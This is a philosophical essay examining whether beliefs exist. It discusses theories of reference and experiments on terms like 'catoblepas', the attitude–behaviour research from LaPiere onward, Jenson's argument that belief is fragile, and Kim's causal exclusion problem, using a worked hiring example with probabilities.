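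Stich had little evidence for this and admitted that he needed more. According to Cohnitz, Stich later began asking people whether Democritus, when he talked about atoms, or Mendel, when he talked about genes, was referring to the same things as modern scientists. After looking at about a hundred responses, he found so little agreement that he abandoned the project.

An obvious objection is that serious error in a theory doesn't always leave it open whether the things it describes exist. The theories of demons and phlogiston were about as wrong as a theory can be, and hardly anyone hesitates to say that neither exists. Stich might still be right about belief, because "belief", unlike "demon", has a plausible candidate for what it refers to. Even Churchland thinks that brains represent the world and that these representations guide behaviour. The dispute is over whether any of these representations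 is enough like a belief.

Stich also argued that the answer would be uninteresting even if there was one. The chain that connects the name "Rebecca" to his daughter is unlike the one that connects "quark" to quarks, and only intuition makes both of them cases of reference. We could invent other relations between words and things, and under some of them "belief" would pick out many states. Stich saw no reason to care about the relation that people's intuitions happen to favour. John Searle and Christopher Gauker convinced him that this argument proved too much, because it would work equally well for "black hole", and whether there are black holes is plainly an interesting question. Cohnitz thinks that the same objection applies to the argument that there is no answer.

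### The catoblepas

Since then, experimenters have tested people's judgements about the terms of mistaken theories more carefully. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) argue that both theories of reference are right some of the time, because people sometimes understand a natural-kind term by its description and sometimes by its causal history, depending on the conversation.

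One of the experimenters' stories was about the catoblepas, a beast from medieval natural history whose head was so heavy that it always hung down. No such animal ever lived, but the descriptions go back to sightings of wildebeest. The experimenters asked some participants what the term referred to and others whether statements containing it were true. The context affected how people interpreted the term, and some participants seemed to contradict themselves.

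Devitt and Porter adapted the story for their own experiments, hoping to vindicate the causal-historical theory. They disliked asking people for theories about reference and preferred to see how people would use the word. In their version, early biologists watched real wildebeest, mistook their rough manes for scales, and wrongly inferred that their breath was poisonous because they ate poisonous plants.

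Researchers asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas, and discarded 27 answers as unclear or irrelevant. Of the other 53 people, 30 (57%) wrote as if catoblepas were real animals that had been misdescribed, and 23 wrote as if catoblepas had never existed. One of the discarded answers combined both views: "They were actually wildebeasts so there is no such thing as Catoblepas."

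Devitt and Porter then asked new participants to judge a single statement as true or false. Of the 38 given the statement that catoblepas were real animals that people in the Middle Ages had described falsely, 34 (89%) agreed. Of the 40 given the statement that catoblepas did not really exist, 33 (82.5%) agreed. Either a realist or an eliminativist about catoblepas could therefore have claimed a large majority by choosing the wording.

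Another 62 people judged both statements, one after the other. Exactly half contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. Their explanations suggested they were unaware that the word might have two meanings. Some said that the animals were real but that the name did not apply to them.

These results fit Stich's suspicion that people have no settled rule for deciding whether a mistaken theory's terms refer, but they don't fit his report that people lose their clear intuitions. When Devitt and Porter asked participants in the single-statement test how confident they were, 92% answered at least 7 out of 10.

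Devitt and Porter blame the contradictions partly on the tests, because participants had only just met the word "catoblepas" and may not have been competent to use it. Devitt and Porter also concluded that no single theory covers every natural-kind term, and that some terms are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some a mixture. Results may differ for familiar words. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 600 people read about cases such as a liquid just like water but not made of H2O. The results did not confirm that words like "water" have two meanings.

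None of these experiments was about the word "belief". It should be a better test than "catoblepas" because people have used it all their lives. But they have never had to use it after a revolution in neuroscience, and the way they use it now may not determine what they should say then.

### The flight to reference

By the late 1990s Stich had come to think that the whole approach was flawed. *The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich 1998) divides it into three stages. A philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that some word does or doesn't refer, and then draws a conclusion about what exists. The eliminativist uses a description theory to argue that "belief" refers to nothing, and concludes that there are no beliefs. Lycan starts from a causal-historical theory and reaches the opposite conclusion.

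To reach the last stage, both sides need a principle like this:

> Something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it.

The principle looks too obvious to need defending, and Bishop and Stich accept that any relation worth calling reference must satisfy it. But they object that neither side has shown that its own relation does. Fitting a description and being at the end of a causal chain pick out different things, so at most one of these relations can satisfy the principle. An eliminativist who says that "belief" fails to refer because nothing fits the description has assumed that reference is a matter of fitting a description.

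Cohnitz replies that we can choose between theories of reference by how well they handle easy cases. Everyone agrees that there are tigers and that there is no phlogiston. If one theory gets nearly all such cases right, we have good reason to trust it in the case of belief, without first assuming anything about belief. Cohnitz also doubts that anyone ever put forward the bad arguments that Stich and his co-authors attack.

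Bishop responds that this reply leaves little use for theories of reference. If we can already tell what exists in all the easy cases, we must have some way of finding out that doesn't depend on a theory of reference, and it isn't clear why we should switch methods for the hard cases. Cohnitz answers that the other method fails in the hard cases, which may be the ones philosophers care about.

Bishop seems to be right that we can decide whether something exists without first agreeing on a theory of reference. Chemists gave up phlogiston because oxygen explained burning better and nothing they found behaved as phlogiston should. Similarly, to decide whether there are beliefs, we mostly need to find out what states people have and what those states do. A theory of reference could at best settle the question if those findings left it open, and the theory would have to be better supported than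 either answer.

Intuitions may not be able to make any theory of reference that secure. Mallon, Machery and colleagues reported in 2009 that in two studies of proper names, Americans were more likely than Chinese participants to give causal-historical answers. They argued that philosophers therefore can't justify a theory of reference by consulting their own intuitions, and that arguments that rely on such a theory fail.

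Pinder suggests that Churchland could avoid this problem by stipulating how "belief" refers instead of trying to discover it. The International Astronomical Union did something similar in 2006, when it gave "planet" a precise definition that excluded Pluto. If it would be useful for psychologists to define belief by the laws of folk psychology, they can do so without asking anyone for intuitions, and then find out whether anything fits the definition.

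A stipulated definition changes the subject if it departs too far from ordinary use. The new definition of "planet" kept eight of the nine familiar planets, but if a new definition of "belief" excluded every state that anyone had ever called a belief, people could reasonably conclude that the definition was wrong.

### The Lycan–Stich argument

Many philosophers who think that beliefs are real still reason much as Lycan did. Hensel, in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, sets the reasoning out as what is now known as the Lycan–Stich argument, a slightly awkward name given how little Stich had come to trust theories of reference:

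1. "Belief" is a natural-kind term.
2. A natural-kind term picks out its kind even if people's theory of the kind contains many false generalisations and gets key features wrong.
3. Natural kinds are part of the causal structure of the world, and don't depend on what anyone thinks.
4. So "belief" probably refers, and beliefs are real.

The argument depends on what it means to call "belief" a natural-kind term. It could mean that people use the word hoping to name a natural kind. That may well be true, but it was also true of "phlogiston", which turned out not to name one. Or it could mean that the word does name a natural kind. Then the conclusion follows, but an eliminativist has no reason to grant the premise.

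Krzysztof Posłajko objects in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* that "belief" is too plastic for the argument to work, because there are many ways of making the word precise and none seems objectively best. We could say that Martin believes in equality because he sincerely says so, or that he doesn't because of how he ranks job applicants. If both uses continue ordinary practice equally well, then the causal chain behind the word doesn't lead to a single kind that psychologists could discover.

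This doesn't mean that nobody believes anything. Posłajko compares beliefs to heads of state. Many exist, and diplomats have good reasons to keep track of them, but some are nearly dictators and others have ceremonial duties like opening hospitals, so there is little of interest to discover about them as a class. Posłajko thinks that people are right to attribute beliefs based on what others say and do, but wrong to infer that each belief is an inner cause, which is a reason to revise the concept of belief rather than eliminate it.

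Hensel has a different worry, about the claim that natural kinds are real. On the strictest accounts, a natural kind has sharp boundaries, a place in a single hierarchy of kinds, and properties that lower-level kinds explain. Hardly anything in science qualifies, and even water and biological species are doubtful. On the loosest accounts, a kind is natural if it supports successful generalisations, but this test is too easy to show that something is real. Belief might pass it, but so might the choleric personality, which physicians attributed to an excess of bile for well over a millennium. Their theory was successful by the standards of the day.

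### Discarding whatever fails

Hensel also complains that the argument lets realists give up any claim about belief that becomes hard to defend. If a critic shows that nothing fits one realist's description of beliefs, another realist can reply that the description was wrong and that beliefs still exist.

One of Hensel's examples starts from Jenson's 2016 argument that cognitive scientists should probably drop the notion of belief. Jenson argued that for the notion to be useful, a single inner representation must influence both what someone says and what they do, and most of a person's beliefs must be consistent with one another. Jenson found it implausible, given the evidence, that any inner state meets both conditions.

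But Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend the existence of beliefs while accepting neither condition. On their account, I could store the belief that Marty loves cheesecake in one part of my mind and the belief that he hates it in another, and act sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. They say Jenson's conditions belong to a false theory of belief.

There is nothing wrong with correcting a theory. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have evidence for their account, and physicists corrected their account of light much more drastically. Hensel worries that there is no limit to how far a theory of belief can be corrected. If "belief" is a natural-kind term, we can't say which claims about belief are essential, so no discovery counts against the existence of beliefs. The claim that beliefs exist eventually becomes compatible with almost any account of the mind. Hensel points out that Churchland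 has always thought that the brain contains representations. If realism about belief requires only that, then Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, is also a realist about belief.

Hensel proposes asking whether the psychological laws in which the concept appears are roughly true. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could then be right about the inner states they posit, and Churchland could still be right about folk psychology. But Hensel admits that there is no agreed list of these laws, so we would again be arguing, as with the ten platitudes, about which to include and how many points to give each.

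Posłajko proposes keeping only two commitments about beliefs, that they have propositional content and that they cause actions. These are the features philosophers care about when they argue over whether beliefs are real. As Posłajko says, nothing stops people from using the word "belief" for states that lack one of these features, but they will then be talking about something else.

Applied to the table, this rule replaces the pass mark with two conditions. A state must have content that can be true or false, and it must help to cause actions. The state that scored 57% on one count and 50% on the other meets both conditions, so it would be a belief on either count. A state that fitted every platitude except the one about causing actions would not be a belief, although it would score 12 out of 14. These conditions are still a choice, and a dispositionalist, who denies that belief has to be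 an inner cause, would choose differently. But the rule does make clear what eliminativists would need to prove. In Ruth's case, they would have to show that nothing in her both represents women and men as equally intelligent and helps to cause the way she ranks the applications.

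## When behaviour stops being evidence of belief

Ruth's colleagues can't see whether any state of her brain both represents women and men as equally intelligent and helps cause her rankings, so they have to judge from what she says and does. How much they can learn from an action depends on how likely she would be to do it with the belief and how likely without it.

### What a fair ranking shows

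Imagine 200 people on hiring panels, half of whom believe that women and men are equally intelligent. Each ranks a set of equally strong applications. Of the 100 who have the belief, 90 rank the women level with the men. So do 30 of the other 100, perhaps because they want to look fair. So 90 of the 120 people who rank them level have the belief. If we knew only that Ruth was one of the 200, the probability that she had the belief would be 0.5. When we learn that she ranked the women level with the men, it rises to 0.75.

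Then we find out that the personnel office had removed the names, so nobody knew which applications came from women. People without the belief would now be just as likely as people with it to rank women and men equally, say 90 in 100 in both groups. Ruth's ranking is therefore not evidence of whether she has the belief, and the probability goes back to 0.5. It doesn't fall to zero, because we have lost a reason to think she has the belief without gaining a reason to think she lacks it.

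Suppose instead that the names were there and Ruth ranked the women lower. Only 10 of the 100 people with the belief do that, compared with 70 of the others. So 10 of the 80 people who rank women lower have the belief, and the probability that Ruth has it falls to 0.125.

| What Ruth did | Chance of this with the belief | Chance of this without it | Probability that she has the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
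| Ranked women level with men | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Ranked them level, but without seeing names | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ranked women lower | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 |

The missing names undercut the evidence for the belief, while the low ranking rebuts the claim that Ruth has it. In general, a failure undercuts the evidence when we discover that the behaviour would have been just as likely without the belief, and rebuts the claim when behaviour that the belief made likely doesn't appear. We can also undercut a rebuttal. If a bullying chairman had made nearly everyone rank women lower, whatever they believed, then Ruth's low ranking would not be evidence either way, and the probability that she has the belief would return to 0.5.

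Ruth's case does not yet threaten the concept of belief. If she freely ranks the women lower, her colleagues will probably conclude that she thinks men are more intelligent, which is another belief. Her behaviour would count against the concept of belief only if it were hard to explain no matter which beliefs we attributed to her. In the 1960s many social psychologists feared they had found a failure that broad, though in a different concept.

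### The hotels that said no

Social psychologists use the word "attitude" more narrowly than philosophers do, to mean a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a church or an ethnic group. These attitudes aren't beliefs, but psychologists learn about them in much the same way, by asking people. For a long time, psychologists assumed that attitudes guide behaviour.

The sociologist Richard LaPiere challenged that assumption in 1934. He had travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians, and only one of the 251 establishments they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the hotels and restaurants to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

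The person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had served the couple, so the words and deeds may not conflict as dramatically as they seem to. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, add that LaPiere asked what people would do, so the replies are evidence of intentions and not of general attitudes. LaPiere was himself suspicious of questionnaires. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes his remark that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, think psychologists have commonly misread the study, and that the gap LaPiere found was between people's true attitudes, meaning their tendencies to act in certain ways, and what a questionnaire measures. If they are right, the study casts doubt on questionnaires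 as evidence of attitudes, but not on the attitudes themselves.

A later experiment found a similar gap. In 2012 researchers emailed bed and breakfasts to ask about a honeymoon booking, and men with male partners got more refusals and more unanswered emails than men with female partners. When the researchers telephoned a different set of establishments, all of them accepted.

Other early studies avoided some of the problems with LaPiere's. In 1937 a psychologist measured students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then let them mark their own tests. The attitudes they reported had almost no correlation with how much they cheated.

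In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of this sort and reported that the correlations between attitudes and behaviour were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". A correlation of 1 would mean that behaviour follows attitudes perfectly, and 0 that the two are unrelated. If half of a group have some attitude and half of the group act as it would lead us to expect, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65% of the people with the attitude act that way, and so do 35% of the people without it. Learning that someone acted that way would then raise the probability that they have the attitude from 0.5 to only 0.65.

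Wicker concluded that there was little evidence for "stable, underlying attitudes within the individual" that influence both words and actions. Ajzen and Fishbein, whose own research played a large part in what followed, describe this as essentially a call to abandon the concept of attitude.

### Asking about the right act

Some psychologists suspected that people were hiding their real attitudes, so they tried disguised questions or measured bodily reactions such as heart rate. The few studies that compared these methods with plain questions found that plain questions predicted behaviour better.

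L. L. Thurstone, who invented one of the first methods of measuring attitudes, had suggested a better explanation in 1931. People with equally favourable attitudes can show them in different ways. One person who likes the church gives it money, and another organises the picnic. So we shouldn't expect someone's attitude to the church to predict a single donation, but it should show up across many different acts. Fishbein and Ajzen tested this in 1974 by asking people which of 100 religious acts they performed. People's attitudes to religion were mostly poor predictors of any one act, but their correlations with the total number of acts ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

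To predict a single act, psychologists have to ask about that act. On Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility, the question and the behaviour must concern the same action, target, context and time. Someone's general view of fitness may be a poor predictor of whether they will exercise for 20 minutes three times a week over the next fortnight, but their attitude to doing exactly that correlated at 0.53 with whether they said they had done it. In eight studies that compared the two kinds of question directly, attitudes to the act itself correlated at 0.54 with behaviour, and general attitudes at 0.13. In the group I described above, the first correlation corresponds to 77% against 23%, and the second to 56.5% against 43.5%.

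Attitudes can also change before people get to act on them. In *Temporal Instability as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, Schwartz (1978) describes sending 286 Israeli students an appeal to tutor blind children. Some of them had answered questions about doing so three or six months earlier. Their answers correlated with their responses to the appeal at 0.47 after three months and 0.13 after six.

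Later reviews found stronger links between attitudes and behaviour than Wicker had. In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), Kraus combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) covered 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation was lower when the difficulty or pressure was greater, as one would expect if people sometimes can't do what they would like to.

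These figures don't simply correct Wicker's, because the later reviews included more studies that asked about the act itself, while most of Wicker's used a broad attitude to predict a single act. Kraus also found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behaviour, so some of the agreement may be between two things people said. For example, in a study of drug users and sex workers, 72.5% of those who intended always to use condoms with casual partners or clients later said they had done so, compared with 37.5% of those who had no such intention. If half of a similar group had the intention, a report of consistent use would raise the probability that a person had it from 0.5 to 0.66, which makes the report useful evidence but far from conclusive.

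Psychologists kept the concept of an attitude but revised their claims about what attitudes predict. This didn't completely vindicate the concept, because general attitudes still predict single acts badly, and a correlation can't by itself show that one inner state causes both what people say and what they do. *Attitudes and behavior*, a review of the literature, argues that the links are strong enough to suggest that important causes are at work, but too weak for what people say to replace observing what they do. However, many of Wicker's weak correlations came from asking about one thing and observing another, so they would have been a poor reason to conclude that people have no attitudes.

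### Jenson's case against belief

Jenson's argument for dropping belief from cognitive science, which Hensel uses to illustrate how realists give ground, has a lot in common with Wicker's. *The Belief Illusion* (Jenson 2015) starts from how people check whether something is real. A thirsty traveller who sees water in the desert goes up to it and touches it, because a mirage that fools the eyes is unlikely to fool the fingers too. Scientists also check one method against another. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin counted thirteen ways of working out how many molecules there are in a standard quantity of any substance. Some relied on the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, others on radioactivity or X-rays, and all of them gave nearly the same number, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules.

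William Wimsatt called a thing robust if several independent ways of detecting it agree. Jenson calls a thing fragile if several independent and apparently reliable ways of detecting it give wildly different results, and nobody can adequately explain the differences away. Jenson thinks phlogiston was fragile, since wood got lighter when it burned but metals got heavier. Jenson also thinks that sufficiently fragile things do not exist, and so takes fragility to rebut the claim that a thing exists, not just to undercut the evidence for it.

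We can detect a belief in two main ways, by asking people what they think or by watching what they do. On the view that Jenson attacks, both should give the same answer because a single state lies behind them. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, for example, drew a diagram of the mind with just one "belief box", which feeds into both reasoning and decisions.

Jenson argues that the two methods often contradict each other. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that people were reluctant to drink lemonade from a sterilised bedpan or eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they agreed that neither would hurt them. People also refused to wear a sweater that had supposedly belonged to Hitler, even after the experimenters said it had been thoroughly washed, as if evil could spread by contact.

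Jenson's other main example is the implicit association test. In one version, people sort faces and words as fast as they can, using one key for white faces and good words and another for black faces and bad words. Then the pairings change, so black faces share a key with good words. Most people are slower the second time, even though most say they like both groups equally.

Conflicts like these could be a bigger problem for belief than Ruth's low ranking was. Martin says that women and men are equally intelligent but ranks women lower. Suppose that people's words match their beliefs 90% of the time, and so do their rankings. If Martin believes they are equally intelligent, his words are expected and his rankings are surprising, so the chance of the combination is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If he believes that men are more intelligent, his words are the surprising part, and the chance is again 0.09.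 Now suppose there is a third possibility, that his words and rankings come from different states, which would give the combination a chance of 0.5. If we had thought this possibility only 10% likely and split the rest evenly between the two beliefs, we should now think it 38% likely.

This is the best way to understand how fragility might rebut something. But Martin could still have beliefs under the third possibility, which is that no single state explains both his words and his rankings. Several theories that keep belief would also lead us to expect that.

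### Do the tests really disagree?

Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, objects that agreement and disagreement between tests are not equally informative. Thirteen different methods are very unlikely to make the same mistake, so if they agree, they are probably right. If two methods disagree, there may be nothing to detect, but one of the methods may instead be faulty, as when two thermometers in the same room give different readings.

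The association test seems to predict behaviour poorly. Ajzen and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which its average correlation with behaviour was 0.15 for racial attitudes. A slow response is therefore weak evidence of how someone will treat other people, let alone of what they believe about them. Jenson accepts that the test may measure preferences rather than beliefs, but argues that we can infer people's beliefs from their preferences. That inference is also uncertain, because someone could associate a group with bad words after seeing many hostile news stories about it, without believing the stories.

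The test also differs from a questionnaire in ways that have nothing to do with belief. In 2008 Keith Payne and two colleagues tried to make the direct and indirect measures as similar as possible. They showed people black or white faces along with Chinese characters. People rated the faces for the direct measure and the characters for the indirect one, on the assumption that their feelings about the faces would affect how they rated the characters. The two measures correlated at 0.64, while the indirect measure correlated with ordinary questionnaires about race at only about 0.25. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from comparing unlike tests, as it had with attitudes, although a correlation of 0.64 still means that some people may say one thing and feel another.

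Rozin's experiments are harder to dismiss, because refusing a drink is ordinary behaviour. But people may refuse because they feel disgust, which doesn't require a belief that the lemonade is urine. If disgust makes refusal just as likely without that belief, then refusal is no evidence of the belief and doesn't contradict what the participants say. Jenson concedes that this could explain the lemonade and the fudge, but finds it less convincing for the sweater, since sweaters aren't disgusting in themselves. Even if they aren't, a person might refuse Hitler's sweater simply because wearing it seems like an insult to his victims. Jenson is also inconsistent about what these people said, writing first that some of them would probably deny believing that the sweater was tainted, and later that they did deny believing that evil can pass into clothing.

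Even the sweater experiment depends on a belief. Presumably people refused the sweater because the experimenters said it was Hitler's and they believed it. Anyone who thought it came from a department store would have had no reason to refuse. The belief that it was Hitler's explains both what people did and what they would have said about whose sweater it was. In *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, Van Leeuwen warns philosophers and psychologists against drawing conclusions that ignore people's large background of mostly accurate factual beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's 2025 examples of belief include dull ones, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Experimenters rarely study such beliefs because people's words and actions seldom conflict over them. A survey of striking conflicts is therefore a poor guide to how often the two methods disagree.

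### Aliefs, fragments and in-between beliefs

Some conflicts between words and actions probably remain even after we allow for bad tests. Philosophers have proposed several ways to explain them without giving up the concept of belief.

Tamar Gendler proposed in 2008 that another sort of state is involved, an "alief", which is an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a certain way to how something appears. Beliefs are available to consciousness and respond to evidence, while aliefs are usually unconscious and unresponsive to it. On this account, people believe that the lemonade is harmless, and an alief makes them recoil from the bedpan, so anyone who used to say that "deep down" they believed it was urine should stop saying so. This is a restriction of belief, since the concept stays the same but no longer applies to whatever causes the recoil.

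Jenson doubts that evidence separates alief from belief so neatly. In a 1975 experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some of them that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10, then admitted that they had made up the scores. People given the high score still thought they were better than others at the task. So conscious beliefs can resist evidence too, and other experiments suggest that training can weaken automatic stereotypes. These results blur the boundary between alief and belief, but they don't show that no boundary exists.

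Jenson also objects that if aliefs determine what people do, the word "belief" fits them at least as well. That would be a serious problem if people usually acted on their aliefs when these conflicted with their beliefs. But a person who can't bring themselves to drink the lemonade presumably wouldn't call a doctor for someone who had drunk it. We need the belief that it is only lemonade to explain that.

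Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't need a new sort of state, since they already hold that people can store contradictory beliefs in separate fragments of the mind. One fragment may guide what Martin says and another how he ranks. As Hensel reports, their view fits evidence that people automatically accept what they hear or read, and that rejecting it takes effort, which distraction can disrupt. Keeping a large set of beliefs consistent may also be beyond any brain. Checking 300 simple claims for consistency by going through every combination of true and false would mean considering about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

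This is a revision. The states in each fragment still have content and still cause actions, but a person's beliefs need not be consistent, and one belief need not control everything the person says and does on a subject. Jenson replies that ordinary people don't allow for contradictory beliefs, because they assume that others are rational. In one experiment, the psychologists Joanna Korman and Bertram Malle asked people to add something that would make sense of odd explanations, such as that an accountant put his books in order because he wanted an ice cream truck to pass. One person suggested that the accountant realised he had made some expensive purchases and wanted to know how much he could spend on ice cream. People do seem to look for reasons before they give up on someone's rationality. But the experiment didn't include any contradictory beliefs, and even if people assume that nobody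 has them, they could be wrong about that and still be right that beliefs exist.

A stronger objection is that fragments make explanation too easy. If Martin ranks women lower, we can say the biased fragment was active, and if he ranks them fairly, we can say the other one was. When a theory makes both results equally likely, neither result is evidence for it. Defenders of fragmentation need to predict when each fragment will be active, for example when people are tired or in a hurry.

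Schwitzgebel's answer, that Martin is somewhere in between believing in equality and not believing in it, also revises the concept of belief, or at least the assumption that everyone either has a belief or lacks it. Ruth, who has all the usual reactions, still clearly believes in equality. Jenson describes Sarah, an imaginary professor who campaigns for civil rights but, as an admissions officer, turns down too many applicants with typically African American names. He objects that calling her "in-between" neither explains her decisions nor suggests how she might change them. The label does neither, but we can still predict a good deal from the details of how she behaves. We can expect her to write another article against racism, and we can see that someone should check her admissions decisions. Because these conclusions come mostly from the details, a dispositionalist has to accept that we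 learn less from the concept of belief about people like Sarah than about people like Ruth.

Jenson would prefer to replace belief with at least two kinds of state. For example, Sarah might have a "control representation" of African Americans as intellectually equal and an "automatic representation" of them as inferior. If automatic representations have more influence when people are tired, she should be more biased late in the day. The other accounts need predictions of this kind, though Jenson only sketches this one.

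But this kind of elimination wouldn't mean that nobody believes anything. Both of Sarah's representations are about something and affect what she does, so both would count as beliefs under Posłajko's two conditions. Jenson compares belief to the category of trees, which is as little use to botanists as the category of weeds, even though trees exist. If psychologists found that automatic and control representations obey different laws, they would have a good reason to split belief in two. Moore argues that they shouldn't drop the general concept until they have worked out what will replace it, and Jenson admits to not having a finished account of the mind.

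## When another causal explanation competes with belief and desire

At the end of a hiring meeting, Ruth raises her hand. Her colleagues assume that she wants to hire the candidate and believes that raising her hand is how to vote yes. A neurologist could instead explain the movement by saying that cells in her motor cortex fired, signals travelled down her spinal cord, and muscles in her shoulder contracted. This explanation doesn't mention what Ruth wants or believes. Ruth's actions are consistent with what she says, so she gives Jenson no reason to doubt that she has beliefs. But if the neurologist's explanation is complete, her belief and desire may look superfluous.

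Grzankowski and colleagues set two requirements for an argument of this kind. They had language models in mind, but the requirements apply to people too:

1. The two explanations must compete, so that anyone who accepts the non-mental one has to reject the mental one.
2. The non-mental explanation must be better, for instance because it explains as much with fewer entities.

Suppose Ruth's arm had gone up because of a muscle spasm. This explanation competes with her colleagues' explanation, because a spasm would have lifted her arm whatever she wanted. The spasm explanation is also better, since it explains why she looked startled and pulled her arm down. When she votes in the ordinary way, cells fire and muscles contract too, but the neurologist has given us no reason to think her arm would have gone up whatever she wanted. The firing of those cells may be part of what her wanting to hire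 someone consists in.

Some philosophers think that even ordinary neural explanations compete with reasons. In 1968 Norman Malcolm argued that if physiology explains why a man climbed a ladder, his goals and beliefs cannot also explain it. Alvin Goldman replied that both explanations could be correct. Jaegwon Kim reopened their dispute in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), defending the principle that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Kim thought that the same behaviour could have both a neural and a belief–desire explanation, but on this principle either one of them is incomplete or they are not independent.

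### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim later applied the same idea to causes. The result is known as the exclusion problem, which Kroedel, in *The Exclusion Problem*, presents as five claims that are each plausible but hard to combine:

- Mental events are distinct from physical events.
- Some mental events have physical effects.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause.
- No effect has more than one cause at a time, unless it is overdetermined.
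- The effects of mental events are not systematically overdetermined.

An effect is overdetermined if it has two causes and either would have been enough, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once. If Ruth's desire and the firing of her brain cells are two different things, and both helped to raise her arm, then the movement seems to be overdetermined. The same would be true of nearly everything people do on purpose, which is hard to believe.

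Kim's own solution was to deny that mental events are distinct from physical ones. If Ruth's desire is a state of her brain, her arm's movement had one cause, which we can describe in two ways. The usual objection is that creatures with very different brains can share a mental state. An octopus might feel pain, for example. Kim answered that human pain and octopus pain are different properties with the same name. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out, we would then have to stop thinking of pain as a single natural kind. If the same is true of belief, the outcome is kind dissolution, but Ruth still has beliefs.

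An eliminativist would rather give up the claim that mental events have physical effects. That alone leads to epiphenomenalism, the view that mental events exist but cause nothing. It eliminates belief only if we also accept, as Posłajko does, that a belief must be the sort of thing that causes actions. Fodor wrote that if his wanting something was not literally responsible for his reaching for it, then "practically everything I believe about anything is false".

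Some dualists can deny that every physical event with a cause has a physical cause, but an eliminativist who expects neuroscience to explain behaviour cannot. That leaves the two claims about overdetermination.

Kroedel gives a counterexample to the idea that an effect with two simultaneous causes must be overdetermined. A court requires a unanimous verdict from a jury of two, both jurors vote to convict, and the defendant goes to prison. Each vote is a cause, but neither would have been enough by itself.

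That doesn't settle the matter for minds and brains, since a desire and a brain state may not be related as two jurors are. Kroedel asks what would have happened if either had occurred without the other. Suppose I have a headache and reach for an aspirin. If the nerve fibres that actually fired hadn't fired but I had still had the headache, other fibres would have had to produce it, and those might not have been connected to my hand in a way that made me reach. So we can't assume, as we can with the firing squad, that either cause would have been enough on its own.

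This works less well if the alternative is only slightly different. If one cell in Ruth's brain had fired a moment later, she would presumably have had the same desire and raised her arm anyway. But even if the movement was overdetermined in some sense, the overdetermination may be harmless. If two gunmen acting independently both hit every victim, that would be an astonishing coincidence. But there is no coincidence if the state of Ruth's brain guarantees that she has the desire. The encyclopedia compares this to Gus stepping on Lilian's toe. Both Gus and his foot cause her pain, and nobody thinks that one of them must not be a cause.

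*Overdetermination and Elimination* argues that Kim has to rule out all cases in which one effect has two sufficient causes that depend on each other, and finds nothing obviously wrong with them. I think the exclusion argument is weakest here, because our reasons for disliking overdetermination come from cases in which the causes are independent.

### Neurons would lose their effects too

If physical causes exclude mental ones, they may also exclude every cause that scientists study outside fundamental physics. The cells in Ruth's brain consist of molecules, and the motions of those molecules are enough to make the cells fire. By Kim's reasoning, the cells would then cause nothing, and smaller particles would exclude the molecules as causes in the same way.

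Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, points out that physicists have not ruled out that matter is infinitely divisible, with new properties at every level. If it is, there is no bottom level for causal powers to drain down to, and it seems that nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, since physicists don't know whether there is a bottom level, nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death. We should obviously reject the lawyer's argument, and Block thinks we should therefore reject the exclusion principle it relies on.

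Kim replied that a mental property and its realiser are not related as large things are to their small parts, so even if the realiser excludes the mental property as a cause, the exclusion need not repeat at every lower level. Block answered that the argument does not need realisers, because it can start from just the claim that mental properties depend on physical ones, as biological and chemical properties also do.

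Other philosophers are less worried about the threat to the rest of science. Some think that biologists' claims about causes are open to metaphysical objections, like anyone else's, and Kim thought the question was how mental properties could have effects, not whether they do. Still, the problem's extension beyond psychology is awkward for an eliminativist such as Churchland, who wants to replace beliefs with brain states. An argument that implies brain cells have no effects can't show that brain cells explain Ruth's actions better than her beliefs do.

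### Two ways for both explanations to be right

Suppose a sealed flask cracks as the water in it boils. It cracks because a few fast molecules hit a weak point in the glass, and also because the water is boiling. The boiling adds no extra blow, but it makes it almost certain that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough. If those few had missed, others would have broken it.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this sort of explanation a program explanation. On their view, Ruth's desire ensures that some brain state will raise her arm, much as the boiling ensured that some molecules would crack the flask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reserve causal "efficacy" for physical properties and allow mental properties a weaker causal "relevance". This removes the competition, but some critics will feel that it gives desire too small a causal role. Jackson and Pettit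 could reply that we learn from the explanation by desire, but not from a list of firing cells, that her arm would have gone up even if somewhat different cells had fired.

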